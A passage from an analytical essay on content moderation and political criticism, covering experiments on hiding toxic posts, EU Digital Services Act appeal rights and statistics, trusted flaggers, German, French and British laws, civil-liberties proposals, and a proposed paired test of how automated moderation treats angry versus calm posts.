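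Field experiments have not so far found that people speak more when a platform hides abuse, as would be expected if abuse keeps them quiet. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by one of the researchers. Participants who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think is partly because toxic posts arouse curiosity. Their own posts were also less toxic, which suggests that hostility spreads from one user to another.

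Grüning and Katsaros also ran an earlier trial on Nextdoor, in 2022, in which the platform hid comments only after a user had reported them. Many people had already read the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. As in the later trial, where hiding offensive posts changed neither visits nor posting, the 100,000 users did not visit or post significantly more. People who had written nothing beforehand did not start writing in either trial.

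These results are less discouraging than they look because only about one in 1,700 post views in the second trial's control group was of an offensive post, so removing 95% of such posts changed very little for most users. If threatening comments on Facebook had been scaring others off, deleting one should have encouraged them to write, but in short threads they wrote less. That may only mean that the deletion ended a fight early, since the researchers counted comments and not how many new people joined in.

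Kalra (2025) tested a much bigger change on a video platform in India, in an experiment that included 8 million people and showed some of them randomly chosen posts. Those users' exposure to toxic posts, many of them aimed at minorities, fell by 27%, and their use of the platform fell by 35%. A random feed also removes posts that people enjoy, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hiding abuse alone.

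Like the research on deletion, all these experiments recruited people who were still using the platform, so they couldn't test whether people whom abuse had already driven away would return. They also covered mainly ordinary users, most of whom don't receive threats. A better test would study people who do, such as local councillors. A platform could hide abusive replies from a random half of the councillors who volunteered, then compare how often the two groups answered voters, held open meetings and stood for re-election.

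Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that abuse silences politicians consists mainly of their own reports, which is no reason to dismiss it. The Reddit users who said they were unlikely to post again were also describing themselves, so anyone who counts their answers as evidence of a chilling effect should take the politicians' answers equally seriously.

### What the public wants moderated

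People's tolerance affects which posts they report, and so which posts a moderator sees. Pradel and colleagues found majority support for moderation only when a post threatened a minority with violence. They also varied the target by social class, religion, sexual orientation and party, and found very low support for acting against incivility or intolerance whichever group the post attacked.

Other surveys give a different impression. Bao and Liu cite one from 2021 in which 71% of Americans wanted tighter rules on toxic content. People may well support strict rules in general but hesitate to delete a particular post. Platforms that use the 71% figure to justify a strict filter would probably delete many posts their users would have kept.

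Neither result shows how much harm the posts do to minorities. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population. If everyone in it wanted a platform to remove posts denying their right to vote, and 20% of everyone else agreed, only 24% of the public would support removal. This would look like indifference even if the posts had frightened the whole group into silence. Researchers would have to study the group itself to find out whether that happens. How much harm justifies removal is a moral question, on which the other 95% have a view but less at stake.

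### Voting, protest and public office

The studies of deletions and warnings covered only activity on the platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted comments, and Katsaros and colleagues counted tweets. Neither group tracked whether users went on to vote or demonstrate, and moderation could make them more or less likely to do so. A man whose post about a minister is removed may decide that politics is pointless and not vote. He may also be angry enough to vote for the first time, which would fit the finding of Valentino and colleagues that anger can raise participation.

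The surveys about abuse reach further, to public appearances and political office, although some people who think of leaving politics will stay.

Researchers could measure the effect on voting with the official turnout records that Phillips and Plutzer used. A platform could look up consenting users in those records whose posts scored just above or just below its deletion threshold, and see whether deletion affected their turnout. Protest is harder to study because there is no official list of who attended. In a country like Iran, compiling one would frighten people away from the next protest.

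## Safeguards: legal duties, platform measures and the demands of civil-liberties groups

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people several chances to recover a wrongly deleted post. It has applied in full since February 2024, and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. Reddit joined that group in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

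The invented post about a minister's skiing holiday can illustrate how useful these rights are. It read, "Somebody should bury this minister. My mother lost her housing benefit and he went skiing." Suppose its author lives in Belgium and a language model deletes the post from Facebook as a threat.

### One deleted post under the Digital Services Act

Article 14 requires Facebook to explain in its terms what it restricts and which tools it uses, including algorithms and human review, as the European Parliament notes in its summary of the law. Facebook must also enforce its rules proportionately and with due regard for fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The article doesn't forbid a rule against rudeness, but a user whose complaint about a minister is deleted over a figure of speech can argue that the deletion is disproportionate, even if the rule's wording covers the post.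 This protection matters because platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own rules, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Under Article 17, Facebook must give the author a statement of reasons that includes the rule applied, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the result. The duty covers downranking as well as deletion. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA violations in 2025, mostly about poorly explained account suspensions and opaque removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

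Platforms also send these statements to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of them from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision. Nobody can link a statement to the post it describes, which is a bigger obstacle for research on political criticism. Researchers can count the posts Facebook deleted as threats, but they can't tell how many of those posts complained about a minister.

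The author can next complain to Facebook, free of charge, under Article 20. Facebook must restore the post if it broke neither the law nor the platform's rules. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the law as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. That wording is loose enough that a reviewer who reads the post and one who approves a model's decision every three seconds could both count as supervising.

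In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram gave people no way to explain their appeals or add evidence, so the author could not have explained what she meant by "bury". Meta has now promised a text box and room for three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A sentence of explanation could settle a case like hers. The promise became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to keep it (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026) is less impressed, pointing out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

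If Facebook rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the author go to an outside dispute body. These bodies must be independent and charge users little or nothing (Hughes, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, 2026). Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre checks whether the platform followed its own policies, interpreted in light of human rights, so an author who broke a rule against rudeness would probably still lose. Its decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). It has since cut that time by about two weeks, but the process is still too slow for a post about next Sunday's vote.

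She might also win and get nothing, because platforms have to deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to obey them. Meta must, however, follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ultimately handled the content as recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. She could still sue, though few people would over one Facebook post.

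Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess every year how their services, including their moderation, might harm civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights, and then to reduce those risks. These duties concern patterns rather than single posts, so Facebook would have to respond if it discovered that it wrongly deleted far more criticism of ministers than praise of them.

So far the reports have emphasised other subjects. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominates this year's reports and that generative AI appears across all kinds of harm. The duty can also encourage the automation that causes wrongful deletions. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reports that an official overview of these risks praised the use of automated systems to detect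 illegal activity. The Commission is still investigating how visible Meta makes political content, and that inquiry may reveal more about the treatment of critics than the annual reports have.

### What the appeal figures mean

Platforms and dispute bodies overturn a large share of the decisions that people challenge. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports. The newest figure is from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

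| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | 74% |

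Much of the 85% probably comes from cases where the platform didn't hand over the post, which allows Appeals Centre Europe to decide for the user by default. It did so in 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026. Users won 88% of the time when those defaults are counted, but 59% where somebody had examined the content. The 59% combines complaints about deleted posts, where the Centre disagreed with 52% of the platform decisions it reviewed, and complaints about reported posts left up, where it disagreed with 63%.

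Even the 52% is weak evidence of how often platforms delete posts by mistake, because people choose which cases to bring. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the authors whose posts were wrongly deleted appeal, but only 5% of the others do. That makes 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 53% of the appeals, although only 10% of the deletions were wrong. Successful appeals would also reveal only 50 of the 100 mistakes.

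Organised campaigns also affect the sample. Three groups that collect hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, and won 68% of them. The rise from 59% to 74% may therefore reflect worse moderation, the arrival of more experienced complainants, or a change in the cases platforms handed over.

The platforms' own reversal rates have a similar weakness. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users appealed and YouTube just under 10%. YouTube's lower rate may mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them. YouTube also accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could discourage people with good complaints from making them. A platform would learn its real error rate by having people judge a random sample of deletions again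 without seeing the first verdict.

### Trusted flaggers

The DSA also speeds up deletion. Under Article 22, national regulators can name organisations with expertise in illegal content as trusted flaggers, and platforms must deal with their reports first. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026).

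In Germany the dispute is about whether "trusted flaggers" are independent of the state. The reporting centre REspect! gets 95% of its funding from the government, according to documents cited by Riffler and McCabe in *German politicians and lawyers worry 'trusted flaggers' of online hate may curb*. The lawyer Ralf Höcker told them this was "a form of state censorship". Parsa Marvi, a Social Democratic member of parliament, replied that the flaggers only report posts, while the platform checks them and decides what to do.

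Marvi describes the law correctly. Platforms remain responsible for checking whether a reported post is illegal, and regulators can suspend or withdraw a flagger's status, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. But a moderator with a long queue may well trust a report from an officially recognised expert. That does little harm when the report concerns a fake bank, but it is riskier when the report concerns an insult to a minister, because the German test for insults depends on context and the minister's own government funds the flagger. A state-funded centre can still be fair, and a privately funded one can have political aims. Publishing how many reports concern officials, and how many of those the platforms or courts rejected, would help people judge whether flaggers are fair.

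The newest proposal goes further because the flagger would be a public authority. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public posts for signs of people smuggling and apply to become a trusted flagger. The agency could also ask national authorities to order removals, according to Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the Commission to withdraw the plan. Smugglers do advertise on social media, and an agency that investigates them will recognise the advertisements. But Frontex is often angrily criticised for its treatment of migrants, and advice to migrants about their rights can use many of the same words as a smuggler's offer. The agency could instead pass its evidence to the police or an independent flagger, without gaining priority for its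 own reports.

### Deadlines and fines in Germany and France

Before the DSA, Germany and France tried to make platforms delete illegal posts faster. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. The offences it covered included insult and defamation, and companies could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures.

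Critics said that a company facing such fines would delete anything doubtful. Suppose a platform earns one cent from a post, and leaving it up carries a one-in-a-million chance of a €50 million fine. The expected fine is €50, so the platform is better off deleting the post even though it is almost certainly legal. The original law did not penalise wrongful deletion.

For *Germany's NetzDG* (2018), Echikson and Knodt looked at the platforms' first reports under the NetzDG law and found that Facebook had removed about 21% of the content people reported under it and Twitter about 11%. They concluded that companies were not simply deleting whatever anyone complained about. But Facebook checked reported posts against its own rules first, and the count leaves out posts that it deleted without a report. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), by Jiménez-Durán, Müller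 and Schwarz, found that far-right users' posts became less hateful after the law, and that hate crimes against refugees fell slightly more in places where far-right Facebook use was common.

The think tank Future of Free Speech reached a more worrying result in *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2023, tracked which ones disappeared, and had lawyers assess whether those were legal. More than 98% of the deleted German comments were. However, page owners and commenters also delete comments, and platforms may forbid legal spam. The study did not compare deletions before and after NetzDG, so it shows that much legal speech disappears but not that the law was responsible. In 2024 Germany replaced most of NetzDG with legislation that implements the DSA.

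France's version, the Avia law, never took effect in full. It would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a report, with a fine of up to €1.25 million for a single failure. The Constitutional Council struck down the main provisions in June 2020, objecting that platforms would have to decide difficult legal questions without a judge, in a very short time and under threat of punishment for even a first mistake. The Council said this could only encourage them to delete reported posts whether or not they were manifestly illegal.

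The DSA has no fixed deadline of this kind. Companies face very large fines under it too, but they can also be fined for ignoring users' complaints or failing to explain deletions. Deleting everything doubtful is therefore no longer the safe choice, at least if regulators enforce both kinds of duty.

### Britain's duty on democratic content

Britain has tried to protect political posts directly. Section 17 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to consider the importance of "content of democratic importance" when they decide whether to delete a post or penalise its author, and to do so in the same way for a wide range of political opinions. The term covers news and users' posts that seem specifically intended to contribute to democratic debate in the United Kingdom.

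The skiing post might not qualify, because its author may have wanted to defend her mother rather than contribute to a debate, and a moderator may see only a personal outburst. A polished article by a think tank would qualify easily, so the duty could give the least help to people who write about how politics has affected them personally. Even a post that qualifies may be removed, because the platform only has to take the post's importance into account.

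The duty was not in force at the end of 2025. It applies only to services that the regulator, Ofcom, lists in a special category, and Ofcom had postponed that list from 2025 to July 2026. Ofcom must also consult on a code of practice and put it before Parliament, so 2027 is the earliest realistic date. A weaker duty already requires all user-to-user services covered by the Act to have particular regard to lawful free expression when they design their safety measures.

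### What civil-liberties groups want

In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, accepted that automated moderation would stay and proposed conditions for it in a two-part series, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). EFF wants companies to use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when they use it. It wants users to be able to explain a post's context when they appeal, and a person to decide the appeal promptly. It says companies should also audit their systems and suppliers for bias and publish human-rights impact assessments. EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate designs that favour or disfavour particular speech.

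Britain's duty on democratic content is hard to reconcile with that last request, since it requires platforms to give one kind of speech extra consideration. EFF asks for particular attention to less widely used languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones, but not to criticism of governments, which is a gap in its list. Its concern about languages is well founded, since leaked documents suggested that Meta's terrorism filters had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. But a system could do equally well in every language and still delete too many angry posts about ministers in each of them.

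EFF builds on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that a coalition of civil-society groups relaunched in 2021. Under the first version, companies should publish removal numbers, notify affected users and let them appeal. The newer version adds that companies should use automation to remove posts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. Because it sets no figure, Meta could defend the 91% precision it reports for Facebook as high enough, even if critics think one wrong removal in eleven is far too many. A useful standard would have to set a maximum error rate for political posts and specify who measures it.

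ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group based in London, has proposed social media councils, independent bodies that would review moderation across several companies according to human-rights standards. The Oversight Board, by contrast, covers only Meta. ARTICLE 19 also works on the rules for flaggers. *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA* (York, 2026) presents the two groups' joint comments and says that EFF wants to preserve platforms' protection from liability for what users post, without which every doubtful post would again be a financial risk.

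The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has urged the largest platforms to leave up as much lawful political speech as they can, and to give users notice and an appeal. It also supported the platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*, because it does not want a government to decide which posts they must carry. These positions are consistent, but they leave critics of government dependent on the companies' goodwill. The DSA partly avoids this problem by regulating procedure. It entitles the woman who wrote the skiing post to an explanation and a second decision without ordering Facebook to carry her opinion.

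### Claims of political bias in the United States

American officials have accused platforms of censorship in broader terms. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship". *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) describes this request as part of a campaign by three federal agencies against what Trump administration officials call a "censorship cartel". Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that reviewed eight years of research for its reply to the commission.

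The review found little evidence that platforms penalise conservatives for their opinions. Some studies found more moderation on the right, but they also found that right-leaning users broke the rules more often. In a 2020 study of YouTube, for example, comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but the difference vanished when the researchers compared videos with similar levels of misinformation, extreme content and dislikes.

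The best-known study, by Mosleh and colleagues in *Nature* (2024), followed 9,000 Twitter accounts from the 2020 election. (Macpherson describes it as a study of Facebook.) Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the quality. Twitter would therefore have suspended Trump's supporters more often even under a neutral rule against such links. The researchers did not know why Twitter suspended each account, so they could not rule out that bias also contributed.

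These findings are good evidence that unequal removals alone don't prove bias, but they don't show that the rules are fair. If a rule bans rudeness and critics of the government are ruder, they will lose more posts, yet a researcher who compares equally rude posts will find no bias. Such a rule is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh that loss. A rule against calls for violence might pass that test even if it affects one side much more, while a rule against swearing at ministers probably would not. Most of the research in the review also concerns misinformation and extremism, so it provides little evidence about angry but accurate complaints.

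### What the practical measures fix and cost

The simplest reform is to write rules that prohibit specific harms instead of a tone. A rule against threatening people, publishing their addresses or denying their rights still allows a furious complaint, whereas "be respectful" does not. Narrower rules also prevent deletions that count as correct only because the rule is too broad. If a language model reviews the posts, the change may take a few sentences of instructions. Such rules don't address the cumulative effect of many insults, but a platform can reduce it by limiting how often one account or a coordinated group may contact the same person, whatever the tone of the messages.

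A platform can also raise the threshold for posts about officials. Suppose that in the opening example a higher threshold halves the error rates on angry and calm posts, but reduces the share of threats and hate caught from 90% to 75%. The platform then spares 620 legitimate posts and misses another 300 harmful ones. Critics still lose posts at more than twice the rate of other people. If the higher threshold covers only posts about officials, officials bear the risk of the extra threats.

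It seems better to keep the old threshold as well as the higher one. Platforms could automatically remove posts above the higher threshold and have people review those between the two thresholds before acting. That takes time and money, though perhaps less than companies suggest. Europeans made 165 million appeals in two years, or about 226,000 a day. If each appeal took two minutes, about 940 people working eight hours a day could read them all. Platforms would need more staff to cover every language and shift, but companies of this size should be able to hire them.

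Human review does not guarantee a correct decision, since people made the mistakes about the Khamenei cartoon and the Japanese hashtag. Reviewers need to see the surrounding conversation and be allowed to take it into account. Making their own decision before seeing the model's output would also help, because a person shown a confident answer may simply agree with it.

Companies could publish error rates by topic and language, which would expose problems that an overall average hides. However, each combination of topic and language would need a large sample. If the true error rate is about 10%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 860 randomly chosen posts. Covering ten topics in each of the EU's 24 official languages would require reviewers to judge more than 200,000 posts. A platform could start with political posts in its most widely used languages and in the languages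 with the most complaints.

To compare how much moderation affects the government's critics and its supporters, auditors have to label political attitudes. A permanent list of who criticised which minister would be very useful to a government that wanted to punish them, so auditors should label a random sample without names and delete the labels afterwards.

Platforms can reduce the number of hard decisions about deletion by first encouraging users to soften their language. A prompt before posting persuaded some Twitter users to tone down their replies, and a language model could suggest a milder version that the author is free to reject. Neither measure helps people who intend their posts to be angry.

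### A paired test

Error rates for real posts leave one question open. If a platform deletes more angry posts than calm ones, the angry ones may also differ in subject, length or accusation. A paired test removes these differences by keeping the criticism and changing only the anger:

| Version | Post |
| --- | --- |
| Calm | The minister cut my mother's housing benefit and then went skiing. He should resign. |
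| Angry | The bloody minister cut my mother's housing benefit and then went skiing! I'm furious. He should bloody well resign! |

Both versions make the same two factual claims and the same demand. Calling the minister a crook would add an accusation, so the two would no longer match. A language model could write the angry versions, but people should check that only the tone has changed.

Suppose that testers write 1,000 such pairs, all within the platform's rules, and submit every post separately to the moderation system. These results are invented:

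| | Angry version kept | Angry version deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm version kept | 900 | 80 |
| Calm version deleted | 10 | 10 |

The system deleted 20 calm posts and 90 angry ones, all of them by mistake. The effect of anger comes from the pairs in which the two versions fared differently:

effect of anger = (only angry deleted − only calm deleted) / all pairs = (80 − 10) / 1,000 = 7 percentage points

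The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2 to 8.8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate can replace the second bracket in the formula from the opening example. With the same mix of angry and calm posts as in that example, critics would lose about one percentage point more of their legitimate posts under this system than other people would.

Two further sets would make the test harder to cheat. In one, the testers replace the minister with the leader of the opposition and keep the anger the same. If the results differ, the system treats the two sides unequally, which the first test could not detect. The other set contains real threats in calm and angry versions, such as a polite message telling the minister when someone will be waiting outside his house with a knife. A good system deletes both versions. Without this set, a platform could get a perfect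 score by deleting nothing.

The test is cheap to run, so a company could repeat it before every change of model or policy. Auditors under the DSA could also demand it. Its main weakness is that invented pairs may not resemble what people write. Real angry posts contain sarcasm, slang and spelling mistakes, so testers should start from real complaints where they can. Testers also can't always separate the anger from the criticism. If Srinivasan is right that anger presents something as a moral wrong, the angry version always conveys slightly more than the calm one.

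### When special treatment protects abuse

People who want to abuse someone will try to use any extra protection for political posts. A man who threatens a councillor can add a sentence about parking charges and claim to be discussing policy. Hendrix (2026), in *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence*, describes unprecedented levels of threats against American public officials, along with assassination attempts and other targeted attacks.

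Platforms also leave up a good deal that their own rules prohibit. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 183 decisions to leave up posts reported for violence or crime, and disagreed with 138 of them. People and groups chose those cases too, so the rate isn't typical. The Polish association NEVER AGAIN brought cases in which prominent politicians had amplified hatred of minorities, and it won 64% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Exempting all political speech from moderation would protect those politicians as well as their critics.

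The protection should therefore depend on what a post does, not on whether it is about politics. A platform could be more lenient when a post attacks how officials use their power, but make no allowance for threats, publishing addresses or denying people's rights. This leniency would help the author of the skiing post but not a politician who calls for the expulsion of a minority.

Officials also differ in how well they can cope with abuse. A national minister has bodyguards and a press office, but a village councillor may meet the person who insulted her when she goes to the bakery. Platforms could give local politicians a filter that hides abusive replies from them but not from anyone else. This would spare councillors some of the abuse without reducing their critics' audience. Somebody would still have to check the hidden replies for threats, and most councillors have no staff to do it.
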